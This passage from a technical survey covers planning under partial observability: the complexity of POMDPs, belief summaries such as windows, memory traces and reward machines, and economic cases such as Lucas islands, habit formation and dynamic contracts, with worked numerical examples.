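where σ² is the variance of the general price level and τ² is the variance of local prices around it. This is one Kalman update with a gain of 1 − θ. Suppose σ² is 1, τ² is 4, and the local price comes in 5 percent above expectations. The seller attributes 1 point to general inflation and 4 points to local demand, and produces more. If the true cause was new money, every seller makes the same mistake and total output rises. In a country with unstable money, where σ² is 16, sellers attribute 4 of the 5 points to general inflation, and the same monetary surprise raises output much less. Lucas put the theory to the test with annual data from eighteen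 countries for 1951 to 1967.

Lecture notes from Reed College describe the information assumption as fairly realistic, because most people specialise more in what they sell than in what they buy. It is less realistic that everyone learns last period's money stock, which removes old uncertainty after one period. *New Classical Models and Unobserved Aggregates*, published by the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1986, drops this assumption. Its agents never see the true money supply and use a Kalman filter to revise their estimate each period from output, prices and a measured money supply. Townsend notes that without shared knowledge of the past, agents on separate islands also have to form beliefs about one another's beliefs, which makes the problem much harder.

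### The cost of planning

Updating a belief over a few regimes takes almost no computing, but finding the best action for every belief can take an enormous amount. One way is to plan over histories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon (the curse of history). Another is to plan over a grid of beliefs, whose size grows exponentially with the number of hidden states (the curse of dimensionality). A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 points for two regimes and more than four trillion for ten.

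Point-based solvers reduce the work by considering only a limited set of beliefs that the agent is likely to reach and keeping the best vector for each. In the two-quarter table, a solver that kept only the plans that are best at 0.58 and 0.80 would give the exact value for beliefs between 0.29 and 0.99, but at 0.2 it would give −0.08 instead of 0. Such solvers can handle much larger problems than exact methods can. However, according to Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, the established algorithms lack either a guarantee of accuracy or a guarantee that they finish in less than exponential time.

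Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees only part of the state. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists. Planning takes polynomial time if the agent sees the whole state, and is NP-complete if it sees nothing, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete but still intractable in the worst case.

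A puzzle shows why planning with hidden states is hard. The agent must set a list of yes-or-no variables, one at a time. One rule, such as "x is yes or y is no", has been drawn at random from a long list and hidden from the agent, which is penalized if its choices break that rule. A plan avoids any risk of a penalty only if it satisfies every rule on the list, and finding such a plan is a classic NP-complete problem. If some of the variables are instead set at random and the agent observes them, it needs a good response to every possible setting, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

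Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites proofs that even getting within a fixed distance of the best value is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that some questions about infinite-horizon problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. With discounting, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. An algorithm can still approximate the best value as closely as one likes, but if the best value exactly equals the given one, no approximation can settle the question. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward instead, even approximation is impossible in general.

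#### When observations are informative

Golowich and colleagues found a large class of easier problems. They call a POMDP γ-observable (this γ is not the discount factor) if, for any two beliefs, the resulting observation probabilities differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. In the two-regime example, γ is 0.6. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has a γ of 1/2.

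Under this condition, the influence of an old belief fades exponentially however the hidden state changes, so a plan that uses only a short window of recent observations is nearly optimal. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm finds such a plan in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n to the power of log n for a problem of size n. For n = 1,000 this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an exponential method. Neither is feasible, so the theorem is more useful for explaining what makes planning hard than as a practical method. Golowich and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this class, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles.

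The condition has to hold for mixtures of states as well as for single states. For example, suppose each of four regimes produces two of four possible observations with equal probability: a or b in regime 1, c or d in regime 2, a or c in regime 3, and b or d in regime 4. Any two regimes have clearly different distributions of observations. But an even mixture of regimes 1 and 2 produces all four observations equally often, and so does an even mixture of 3 and 4. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when only single states are easy to tell apart.

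Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule can guess the state from the current observation alone and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Guessing "strong" after a high rate and "weak" after a low one gives ρ = 0.8. The chance that five quarterly guesses in a row are all wrong is then 0.03 percent. The agent does not know which guesses were right, so the algorithm tracks the probability that the last correct guess came one quarter ago, two quarters ago and so on. It uses this short list in place of the full belief. For any fixed ρ, planning again takes quasi-polynomial time. A computer can also find the best ρ quickly, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

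Other recent work studies revealing POMDPs, in which the agent sees the true state now and then.

| Problem | General POMDP | Revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Best value over a finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Approximate long-run average reward | impossible in general | EXPTIME-complete |
| Approximate probability of ever reaching a goal | impossible in general | exponential time |

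Bovy and colleagues proved the finite-horizon result for revealing POMDPs and showed that the problem is NP-complete if the agent sees either the state or nothing. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves the result on average rewards, and *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves the one on reaching a goal. Algorithms can solve EXPTIME-complete problems, but they need exponential time in the worst case.

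The first row is consistent with the quasi-polynomial algorithms because it concerns exact planning, while the algorithms plan approximately. Both apply to an agent that sees the state half of the time, which can decode it with ρ = 1/2. Bovy and colleagues' proof depends on the chance that this agent never sees the state, which an exact planner has to account for even though it is about one in 10³⁰ after 100 steps. An approximate planner can ignore it.

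Planning can take more computation when the agent is unsure which model is correct. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives an algorithm that plans for the worst of several POMDPs in polynomial space, so in general the task is no harder than planning for one. But Bovy and colleagues prove that the task is PSPACE-complete even when each observation corresponds to exactly one state, if the agent does not know which. Planning for a single model of that kind takes only polynomial time.

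#### Beliefs about a distribution of wealth

A household that sees only prices meets none of the favourable conditions. Economies A and B had different distributions of wealth but the same interest rate, so γ is zero. If a thousand distributions lead to the same price, no rule for guessing the distribution from the price can have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right for every one of them, so ρ is at most 0.001. The running time of Dobson and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with 1/ρ.

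The hardness proofs do not settle the household's case either, because their logic puzzles rely on actions that change the hidden state, and a price-taker's saving does not change it. The household's problem is hard because its belief has to be a probability distribution over possible distributions of wealth. If wealth is represented by a histogram of 100,000 cells, even a Kalman filter, which assumes a linear economy, would have to store a table of ten billion variances and covariances.

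## Shorter summaries of the past

A household cannot store or update a belief about the whole distribution of wealth, so it has to act on a smaller summary. Some summaries lose nothing that matters for decisions. Others have a bound on the loss, and many have no guarantee on how much they lose.

### Information states

An information state is a summary of the history that predicts rewards and its own next value as well as the full history does. Let σ(h) be the summary of history h. Two conditions must hold for every history h and action a:

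E[ reward | h, a ] = E[ reward | σ(h), a ]

P( next summary | h, a ) = P( next summary | σ(h), a )

A summary that meets both conditions can replace the state in the Bellman equation, and the resulting policy is as good as any that uses the full history. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* by working backwards from the last period. If tomorrow's values are the same whether the agent uses the summary or the history, the two conditions ensure that today's values are the same too.

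The full history and the belief are both information states, but some problems have much simpler ones. Suppose a machine wears out in hidden stages and its owner can pay to inspect it. The condition the owner left it in after the last inspection, together with the time since then, is an information state. The owner can keep track of both without knowing the probabilities of wear, which are needed to compute a belief.

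An information state need not predict everything the agent sees. For example, the agent can ignore a television showing random noise if the noise affects neither rewards nor anything else that matters.

In the two-regime example, the average payoff from investing is 3b − 2, where b is the probability that the economy is strong. Any summary that predicts this payoff correctly must determine b. During a run of high rates, b rises to 0.80, 0.92, 0.95 and so on, without ever repeating a value. So no summary with a finite number of possible values is an information state, even in this small economy.

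### What prediction errors can cost

Subramanian and colleagues relax both conditions. In an approximate information state, the predicted reward is off by at most ε after any history, and the predicted probabilities of the next summary are off by at most δ. The agent solves the Bellman equation as if these predictions were exact. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* gives the bound on what it loses, compared with the best policy that uses the full history:

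loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (ε + γδρ)

ρ measures how much a wrong forecast of the next summary can matter. If δ is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, ρ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values in the agent's approximate solution.

The bound comes from adding up errors period by period. The error in today's value is at most the error in today's reward, plus the error from misjudging where the agent will be tomorrow, plus the discounted error in tomorrow's value. Summing over all periods gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The factor 2 appears because the approximate value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent follows.

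At a discount factor of 0.95, 2/(1 − γ) is 40, so an error of 0.01 in predicted payoffs can lower the total payoff by at most 0.4 if the other predictions are exact. The bound is much less informative for crude summaries. Suppose the agent in the two-regime example remembers only the latest rate. It predicts that investing after a high rate earns 0.40, but if the high rate follows a long run of low ones, the true figure is about −0.89. With errors of this size the bound exceeds 50, although no policy can earn more than 20 in total and the true loss is about 1.3.

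The bound is loose because it uses the worst history, however rare, and because it includes errors that do not change the decision. An agent that estimates b at 0.80 when it is 0.95 makes a poor forecast but still makes the right decision to invest. Small prediction errors are enough for good decisions, but they are not necessary.

A learning program can estimate ε and δ from data and adjust its summary to reduce them. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like many works, starts from the observation that exact beliefs take too much computation. Deep reinforcement learning therefore trains a network to produce a summary instead.

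### Agent states

An agent state is whatever summary the agent actually keeps and updates. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, write the update as

new agent state = f(old agent state, action, new observation, random number)

The definition does not require an agent state to be useful for prediction. The latest interest rate is an agent state, and so is the number of quarters since the agent last invested. A belief that the agent updates by Bayes' rule is both an agent state and an information state.

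Dong and colleagues' agent state also includes what the agent has learned, such as its table of action values, and internal data such as a clock. Only the part that describes the agent's current situation matters here.

An agent can do well even if its state predicts badly. In one of their examples, a service station earns $1 for each arriving customer and can serve at a slow speed for free or at a fast speed for $0.50 a period. Slow service hurts the station's reputation, so the chance of a new arrival depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers. The agent state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation, so it cannot predict arrivals. Yet the best policy is to serve fast all the time, which earns $0.50 a period, and a learning agent with this state finds that fast service pays.

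In an ordinary MDP, some fixed rule from states to actions is always optimal. That guarantee is also lost when the agent state is not an information state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* describes a row of cells in which the agent sees only one of two colours. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell along, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that remembers its actions always knows where it is, so it can earn 1 every period, which is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best fixed rule from colours to actions is worth only about 4.0. The best rule that can also depend on the date is worth 10, because an agent that makes no mistakes is always in the cell that matches the date.

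How much performance an agent loses by acting on an agent state instead of its full history depends on the environment. In *Adaptive Agent Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) let the agent choose its update rule as well as its policy. They prove that a form of Q-learning converges for any fixed update rule that meets their conditions, but they point out that no bound on the distance from the optimum is possible without further assumptions about the environment. One such assumption is that a summary's errors shrink over time instead of accumulating.

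### Windows of recent observations

The simplest agent state is a window of the last few observations, sometimes with the actions taken in between. In the two-regime example, an agent with a window of one rate does best by investing whenever the rate is high. Out of every 1,000 quarters, 500 have a high rate, and the economy is strong in 400 of those 500. Investing in all 500 earns 400 − 2 × 100 = 200, or 0.200 per quarter averaged over all 1,000.

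With two rates, the agent can separate the 500 quarters into two groups. In 322 of them the previous rate was also high. The economy is strong in 296 of these, so investing earns 296 − 2 × 26 = 244. In the other 178 the previous rate was low. The economy is strong in 104 of these, so investing earns 104 − 2 × 74 = −44. The agent stops investing in the second group, and its average rises to 0.244.

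With a third rate, the agent can split those 178 quarters again. In about 82 of them the rates were high, low, high, and investing earns 61.6 − 2 × 20.2 = 21.2. In the other 96 the rates were low, low, high, and investing loses 65.2. The agent therefore invests in the 82 quarters too, which raises its average to 0.265.

| What the agent remembers | When it invests | Average payoff per quarter |
|---|---|---|
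| last rate | rate is high | 0.200 |
| last two rates | both are high | 0.244 |
| last three rates | latest is high, and so is at least one of the other two | 0.265 |
| last four rates | as with three, but not after low, high, low, high | 0.269 |
| all rates | belief is above 2/3 | 0.272 |
| sees the regime | economy is strong | 0.500 |

An extra rate helps only when it changes a decision. The fourth rate changes the decision in 31 of the 1,000 quarters, and in those quarters investing would have lost 0.11 on average. Older rates also move the belief less, because the regime may have changed since. An agent that remembers three rates earns about 98 percent of what it would with unlimited memory. The remaining gap, from 0.272 to 0.500, comes from noise in the rates, and no amount of memory can close it.

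#### Filter stability

A window works well when the filter is stable, meaning that the effect of the starting belief fades as observations accumulate. Suppose one agent is certain that last quarter was strong and another that it was weak. After three high rates, their beliefs are 0.96 and 0.88. Mixed evidence brings their beliefs together more slowly. After a high, a low and a high rate, they are 0.86 and 0.49.

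Kara and Yüksel turn this into a method in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020). Their agent remembers only the last N periods. It starts from a fixed belief about the state N periods ago and updates it with the observations since then. If the filter is stable, the result is close to the true belief, whatever the true belief was N periods ago.

Their bound depends on how much the states overlap. To find the overlap of two states, take each possible outcome, note the smaller of its two probabilities, and add these up. In the two-regime example, the overlap in next quarter's regime is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the overlap in the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. With more than two states, the smallest overlap of any pair counts. Then

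α = (1 − overlap of next states) × (2 − overlap of observations)

The first factor is small when the hidden state changes quickly, because both agents then expect much the same future. The second factor accounts for how a new observation can drive two beliefs apart. For example, observing a high rate moves beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.80 and 0.31.

If α is below 1, the average distance between the two beliefs shrinks at least as fast as αᴺ. Kara and Yüksel prove that the loss from using a window is then at most K × αᴺ × γᴺ, where K does not depend on N. The factor γᴺ appears because the window holds the whole history during the first N periods, so any loss comes later.

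The two-regime example doesn't meet this condition, because α is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28. If regimes persisted with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, α would be 0.64, and a window of ten quarters would reduce αᴺ to about 0.01. The theorem also requires heavy discounting, with γ below 0.2 for the constants that Kara and Yüksel derive. They prove a second bound that allows much higher discount factors, but it measures forgetting by the worst possible sequence of observations instead of the average one.

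Kara and Yüksel stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report an example in which the filter forgets its starting point even though the condition fails. The same happens in the two-regime example, where the rates are informative enough for the theorem of Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi to guarantee that the influence of old beliefs fades exponentially.

A household that sees only prices has α = 2, the worst possible value. The distribution of wealth evolves deterministically, so two different distributions can lead to two different ones, and distributions that imply different prices never produce the same observation. The effect of the economy's starting point may still fade, as it does when old capital wears out, but this theorem cannot be used to show that.

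### Fading memory traces

Windows become expensive quickly, because each extra rate doubles the number of possible windows. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a cheaper summary, an average of all past observations in which older ones count less:

z ← λz + (1 − λ)y

Here y is the new observation, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly old observations fade from the trace. With several kinds of observation, the trace has one such average for each.

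In the two-regime example, we can record a high rate as 1 and a low rate as 0. Suppose λ is 1/2 and the agent invests whenever the trace is above 2/3. Two high rates in a row always bring the trace to at least 0.75, so the agent invests. A high rate after two low ones leaves it at 0.625 or less, so the agent holds. After high, high, low, high, the trace is at least 0.6875, so the agent invests. This rule earns about 0.272 per quarter, the same to three decimals as using the exact belief. The threshold for the belief is also 2/3, by coincidence. The agent updates a single number without knowing any probabilities, though it has to find the right threshold by trial and error.

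#### Fast and slow forgetting

Eberhard and colleagues prove that if λ is a fraction and the observations are suitably coded, different finite histories always produce different traces, so in principle one could recover the entire past from a trace. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) compares this to zooming in on a picture, with finer detail revealing older observations.

A learner cannot zoom in without limit. To react to an old observation, its decision rule has to respond sharply to tiny differences in the trace, and sharp rules take more data to learn. Eberhard and colleagues therefore compare windows with rules whose steepness is limited. They find that

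- when λ is below 1/2 (fast forgetting), traces and windows are equally good, both in what they can represent and in how much data they need
- when λ is 1/2 or more (slow forgetting), traces can need far less data in some environments.

They also prove that no environment is easy to learn with windows but hard with traces.

When observations are noisy and the state rarely changes, slow forgetting works well because averaging removes the noise. If the state changes often, old observations are misleading and fast forgetting is better. Eberhard and colleagues show this in a chain with two hidden states, which has the same form as the two-regime example.

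#### When no short window works

In the T-maze, an agent sees a colour at the entrance to a corridor. The colour indicates whether the reward will be up or down at the far end, and every tile in between looks the same. If the corridor has 20 tiles, an agent whose window holds 19 observations has forgotten the colour when it has to choose, so it is right half of the time, the same as an agent with a window of one. Extra memory doesn't help until the window covers the entire corridor, unlike in the two-regime example, where it brings steady, diminishing gains.

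The filter in the T-maze is not stable. An agent that enters the corridor with the wrong belief about the reward will still hold that belief at the end, because nothing it sees on the way corrects it. The same can happen in an economy. If a government announces in January that it will cut a tax in December, and nothing in between reflects the announcement, a household that remembers only six months of prices will miss the news.

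A trace scales much better than a window. The maze has four kinds of observation, so the number of possible windows grows like 4ᵏ for a corridor of length k, reaching about a trillion at 20 tiles. With λ = (k − 1)/k, the corresponding measure of complexity for traces grows only like k³. At 20 tiles λ is 0.95, and the colour still has a weight of about 0.019 at the end of the corridor. With λ = 1/2, its weight would be about one millionth.

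Eberhard and colleagues also trained neural networks in the maze with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy gradient method. One version received a window as long as the corridor, and another received the current observation and one slow trace. In long corridors, the version with the trace succeeded more often, because very long windows made the networks too large to train easily.

In the T-maze, the corridor adds nothing to the trace that could be confused with the colour. A household whose trace mixes twenty years of changing prices lacks this advantage. Eberhard and colleagues leave open which environments in general are easy to learn with traces.

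### Predictions in place of hidden states

A predictive state representation describes the present by the probabilities of what the agent could observe next, without using hidden states. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 2001. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The representation consists of the predictions for a few core tests, from which the agent can calculate the prediction for any other test.

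In the two-regime example, one prediction is enough: the probability p that the next rate is high. The agent updates it by

p ← (0.9p − 0.128) / p after a high rate

p ← (0.228 − 0.1p) / (1 − p) after a low rate

The numerator in the first line is the probability that the next two rates are both high, so dividing by p gives the probability of a second high rate once the first has appeared. Starting from 0.5, p rises to 0.644 after one high rate and to 0.70 after another. The belief gives the same forecasts, since p = 0.26 + 0.48b, but the update for p uses only interest rates, and the agent could estimate its constants by counting how often high and low rates follow one another.

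Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that a POMDP with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests. This bound is of little help to a household, whose hidden state can be any of an enormous number of wealth distributions. Still, the idea of summarizing the past with predictions of future observations fits Moll's proposal that households forecast prices directly, since next year's interest rate is something they will observe.

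Subramanian and colleagues note that an information state must predict rewards, whereas a predictive state representation may not. In the example, the agent should invest when p is above 0.58. It cannot learn this from rates alone, because rates would follow the same patterns if a high rate signalled a weak economy, in which case it should invest when p is below 0.42. Only data on payoffs can distinguish the two cases.

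### Big worlds

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can neither see the full state of the world nor store the best action for every state, so no summary it could feasibly keep is sufficient. On this view, an agent should use its limited memory as well as possible instead of trying to find an information state.

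An economy seems to fit this description because it contains many other agents as complicated as the learner. A household would need more memory than all the others combined to track what each of them remembers.

However, a large world can have a small information state if most of it doesn't affect the agent's rewards. The agent can ignore the noise on the television, no matter how complicated it is. Krusell and Smith's economy is close to this case, because average capital and productivity forecast prices almost as well as the entire distribution does. So the hypothesis is more convincing for economies in which the details of the distribution affect prices, as in Gordon's overlapping-generations example, than for economies that are merely large.

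Dong and colleagues show that their agent's long-run loss per period is at most a constant times the distortion of its state, which measures the error from using that state to predict the best achievable value. The time the agent needs to approach this level depends on the number of agent states and on how long it takes to evaluate a policy, but not on the complexity of the environment. However, the agent cannot measure the distortion, because it would have to know the best achievable values, which is impossible in a big world.

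## Rewards and rules that depend on the past

A problem can lack the Markov property even when the agent sees everything around it, because the reward or the rules may depend on earlier events. For example, an insurer sets a driver's premium based on past accidents. The driver knows about these accidents, but a state that describes only the car and the road leaves them out.

### Rewards for past behaviour

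In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove studied decision processes with non-Markovian rewards, where the reward R(s₀, …, sₙ) depends on the whole sequence of states so far but the transition probabilities remain Markov. In one example, a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) points out that a robot without memory may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much the coffee costs.

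A small delivery task shows the size of the loss. A courier moves along three cells in a row: a depot, a hall and an office. It starts in the hall, and at each step it moves one cell or waits. Reaching the office gives a reward of 10 and ends the task if the courier has collected a parcel at the depot. Otherwise the reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and the state includes only the courier's position.

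In the hall, the courier should turn towards the depot before it has collected the parcel and towards the office afterwards. A rule based on position alone cannot do both. Always turning the same way earns nothing, and the best position-only rule is to toss a fair coin in the hall each time, which is worth 5.72. A courier that remembers whether it has been to the depot delivers on the third step, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

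Bacchus and colleagues restore the Markov property by adding to each state a label that records the relevant part of the past. The designer writes the condition for the reward as a logical formula about earlier events, and an algorithm works out what must have been true one step ago for the formula to hold now. For example, "the courier has been to the depot" is true now if the courier is at the depot or if the statement was true one step ago, so one bit is enough to track it. An optimal policy for the labelled states is also optimal for the original problem.

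Other conditions need much longer labels. If the reward depends on whether something happened exactly n steps ago, the label has to record whether it happened at each of the last n steps. That takes 2ⁿ different labels, or 1,024 for n = 10.

### Reward machines

A reward machine presents the same idea as a diagram of stages. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a set of final states, and two functions. One function gives the next machine state after each event, and the other gives the reward. A separate labelling function reports which events have just occurred. The courier's machine needs two states besides the final one:

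| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not collected | reaches depot | collected | 0 |
| not collected | reaches office | not collected | 0 |
| collected | reaches depot | collected | 0 |
| collected | reaches office | finished | 10 |

The courier's position and the machine state together have the Markov property, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies to the pair. The hall has a value of 8.1 before the courier collects the parcel and 10 afterwards. Q-learning can find these values if its table has a separate row for each pair of position and machine state.

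An agent that knows the machine can learn faster because it can use each step to work out what would have happened in the other machine states. If the courier walks into the office without a parcel, it earns nothing, but it can still update its estimate for arriving with one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such updates counterfactual experiences.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot count without limit. A machine with 101 states can count to 100, but no reward machine can reward a robot for serving exactly as many cups of coffee as people have ordered if the number of orders has no limit.

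### Regular decision processes

Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo extended the approach to transition probabilities in *Regular Decision Processes* (2019). In one of their examples, the chance that a car trip ends in damage can't be determined from today's weather alone. The chance is 20 percent if it has rained, then frozen, and stayed cold since, but 2 percent if it has only rained and stayed fairly cool.

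In a regular decision process, a finite automaton reads each action and observation and moves to a definite next state. The automaton state and the next action then determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. In *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025) describe these processes as the POMDPs in which the history determines the hidden state. An agent that knows the automaton can therefore always work out the current state from the history.

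A window of recent observations is a simple automaton, but other automata can keep a record of an event for any length of time. If the courier can wait in the hall indefinitely, its visit to the depot may drop out of any fixed window, but the two-state machine keeps a record of it.

The two-regime economy is not a regular decision process, because the rates never reveal the regime with certainty. But Brafman and De Giacomo show that regular decision processes can approximate any POMDP as closely as one likes. In this economy, an agent whose automaton stores the last four interest rates earns almost as much as one that tracks the exact belief.

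### Learning an unknown automaton

If a designer supplies the automaton, the agent has to learn only the probabilities. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) bound the reward an agent loses while it learns them. An agent without the automaton also has to discover which past events matter.

Deb and colleagues learn the automaton from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Their algorithm merges two histories into one state if what follows them looks the same. With limited data, it is hard to decide what counts as the same. An earlier algorithm, RegORL, compared the probabilities of individual future sequences. In a T-maze where the agent sees one of two patterns at random on every corridor tile, each extra tile halves the probability of every sequence, so the measured difference between "reward up" and "reward down" halves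 too.

Deb and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of simple patterns, such as "a reward follows a move north at some point". If the recorded agent turns north half of the time, this pattern has probability 0.5 in one case and 0 in the other, however long the corridor is. The guarantee requires an amount of data that grows with the inverse square of the difference between the probabilities being compared, so in a corridor of ten tiles the new test needs roughly a million times less data.

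Experiments tested the pattern-based algorithm on five small tasks. In a T-maze, it earned the maximum reward of 4, while the established program FlexFringe earned 0. In Mini-hall, it earned 0.86 and FlexFringe earned 0.33. However, the pattern-based algorithm's automaton for Mini-hall had 6,098 states, a lot for such a small environment.

No algorithm can learn the automaton from data that lack the necessary evidence. Suppose every recorded courier went to the depot first, then to the office, and was paid. The records fit both the true rule and a rule under which the office always pays. One trip straight to the office would show which rule is true, but no number of additional records of the usual kind would. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that in such cases the relative odds of the two models never change. This can happen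 even if the recorded agents visited every state of the automaton.

Murjani and Patel also give a fast algorithm that takes two candidate models and the policy that produced the data. It either certifies that the data can never distinguish the models or identifies the missing experiment. In three of their four test environments, the policy that produced the data violated the assumption behind RegORL's guarantee. Random exploration easily found missing experiments of two to four steps. When the experiment took eight steps, five random episodes changed the odds between the models by a factor of about 1.15 on average, while five designed episodes changed them by a factor of about 1,000. The algorithm compares only two models that someone has already written down, so it cannot show that the data rule out every other model.

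Many methods for learning reward machines assume that the same situation always gives exactly the same reward, so noisy rewards cause a further problem. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* and prove that their algorithm still reaches an optimal policy in the limit. An investor's payoffs are noisy, so economic applications would need a method that can handle noise.

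### Habits

In economics, non-Markovian rewards arise when people judge their consumption against what they are used to. In a simple model of habit formation, a household that consumes c this year and consumed x last year gets utility log(c − 0.5x). Consuming 10 this year gives utility log 5 ≈ 1.61 if the household consumed 10 last year, but only log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it consumed 16.

Adding last year's consumption to the state restores the Markov property:

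V(b, x) = max over c of { log(c − 0.5x) + γ E[ V(b′, c) ] }

Here b is wealth, and income and prices are left out for brevity. This year's choice c becomes next year's x, so the household takes into account that spending more now will make next year's spending less satisfying.

Suppose a household has 30 to spend over two years, with no interest or discounting. Without habits, it would spend 15 each year. With habits, it spends 12.5 and then 17.5 if it consumed 10 the year before, but 14 and then 16 if it consumed 16 the year before. So two households with the same wealth and prospects spend differently if their past consumption differed.

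Habits may also build up slowly, so that x is a fading average of all past consumption, x ← λx + (1 − λ)c. This has the same form as the memory traces of Eberhard and colleagues. A trace of interest rates only approximates the relevant past, but the habit summarizes it exactly because the model assumes that past consumption affects utility only through x.

### Promised utility

In a long-term contract, this year's pay may depend on results from many years ago. A firm that cannot see how hard its worker tries has to reward good results, and spreading the reward over several years is cheaper. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, proved that one number, the expected discounted utility that the contract still promises the worker, can replace the whole history of results.

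In a two-year example, the worker each year either makes an effort, which lowers utility by 1 unit and gives a 50 percent chance of success, or shirks and fails for certain. A wage w gives utility √w. There is no discounting, the worker cannot leave early, and the firm wants effort in both years.

Effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success by one half, so success must be worth at least 2 units of utility more than failure. Suppose the firm enters the second year owing the worker an expected utility of v. The cheapest contract gives utility v after failure and v + 2 after success. The wages are then v² and (v + 2)², and the expected wage is

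C(v) = ½v² + ½(v + 2)² = (v + 1)² + 1

Suppose the firm begins the first year having promised the worker 3 units over the whole contract. By the same reasoning, the worker must receive 3 after failure and 5 after success, but the firm can now divide each amount between a wage w today and a promise v′ for next year. The total cost w + C(v′) is lowest when √w = v′ + 1.

| First-year result | First-year wage | Promise for year two | Second-year wage after success | Second-year wage after failure |
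|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 9 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| failure | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

A success in the second year pays 16 or 9, depending on the first year's result. The firm does not need to remember that result as long as it knows whether it promised 2 or 1. In a twenty-year contract there would be over a million possible sequences of results, but the promise would still be a single number. The two-year contract costs the firm 14 on average, and it would cost 14.5 if the second year's terms had to be the same after success and failure.

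The state has to include the promise because the firm would later prefer to break it. At the start of the second year, a firm that owes 2 expects to pay 10 in wages, but it would expect to pay only 5 if it owed 1. A Bellman equation that lets the firm choose the cheapest plan anew each year would therefore give the wrong contract. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, study a general class of such problems, in which today's constraints depend on future decisions. They add a variable that summarises earlier commitments and derive an equation similar to Bellman's.

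Their variable acts as a weight on the worker's utility. In the example, the weight equals the firm's marginal cost of promising utility. It starts at 5 and rises to 6 after a success or falls to 4 after a failure. The weights 6 and 4 carry the same information as the promises 2 and 1.

One number, the promise, is no longer enough if the worker can save in secret. After a first-year success, a little extra money is worth 1/6 of a unit of utility per unit of money now, but 3/16 on average next year, so the worker would like to save. Savings are worth most after a failure, so a worker who saves would rather shirk, and the contract no longer motivates effort. Werning's *Repeated Moral-Hazard with Unmonitored Wealth* adds the worker's marginal utility, the value of a little extra money, as a second state variable. The promise alone also fails if past effort, which the firm cannot see, affects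 later results.

### Finite summaries, hidden states and neither

Two histories are equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all later observations and rewards, whatever the agent does next. An exact summary for prediction needs a different value for each group of equivalent histories. If there are finitely many groups, a finite automaton can track which one the current history belongs to.

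Even with infinitely many groups of histories, the summary may still be short, like a habit or a promise. The belief in the two-regime economy is also a single number, though no finite automaton can track it exactly. Adding the regime to the state would restore the Markov property, but the agent cannot work out the regime from its history.

In some problems neither remedy works. Suppose an examiner picks a past quarter at random and gives the agent a reward of 1 for saying correctly whether the interest rate was high in that quarter. Any two different records of the same length differ in at least one quarter, so some question has a different answer for each. The agent has to keep the entire record, and no model with a fixed, finite number of hidden states can reproduce the problem.

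| Problem | What restores the Markov property | Can the agent work it out from its history? |
|---|---|---|
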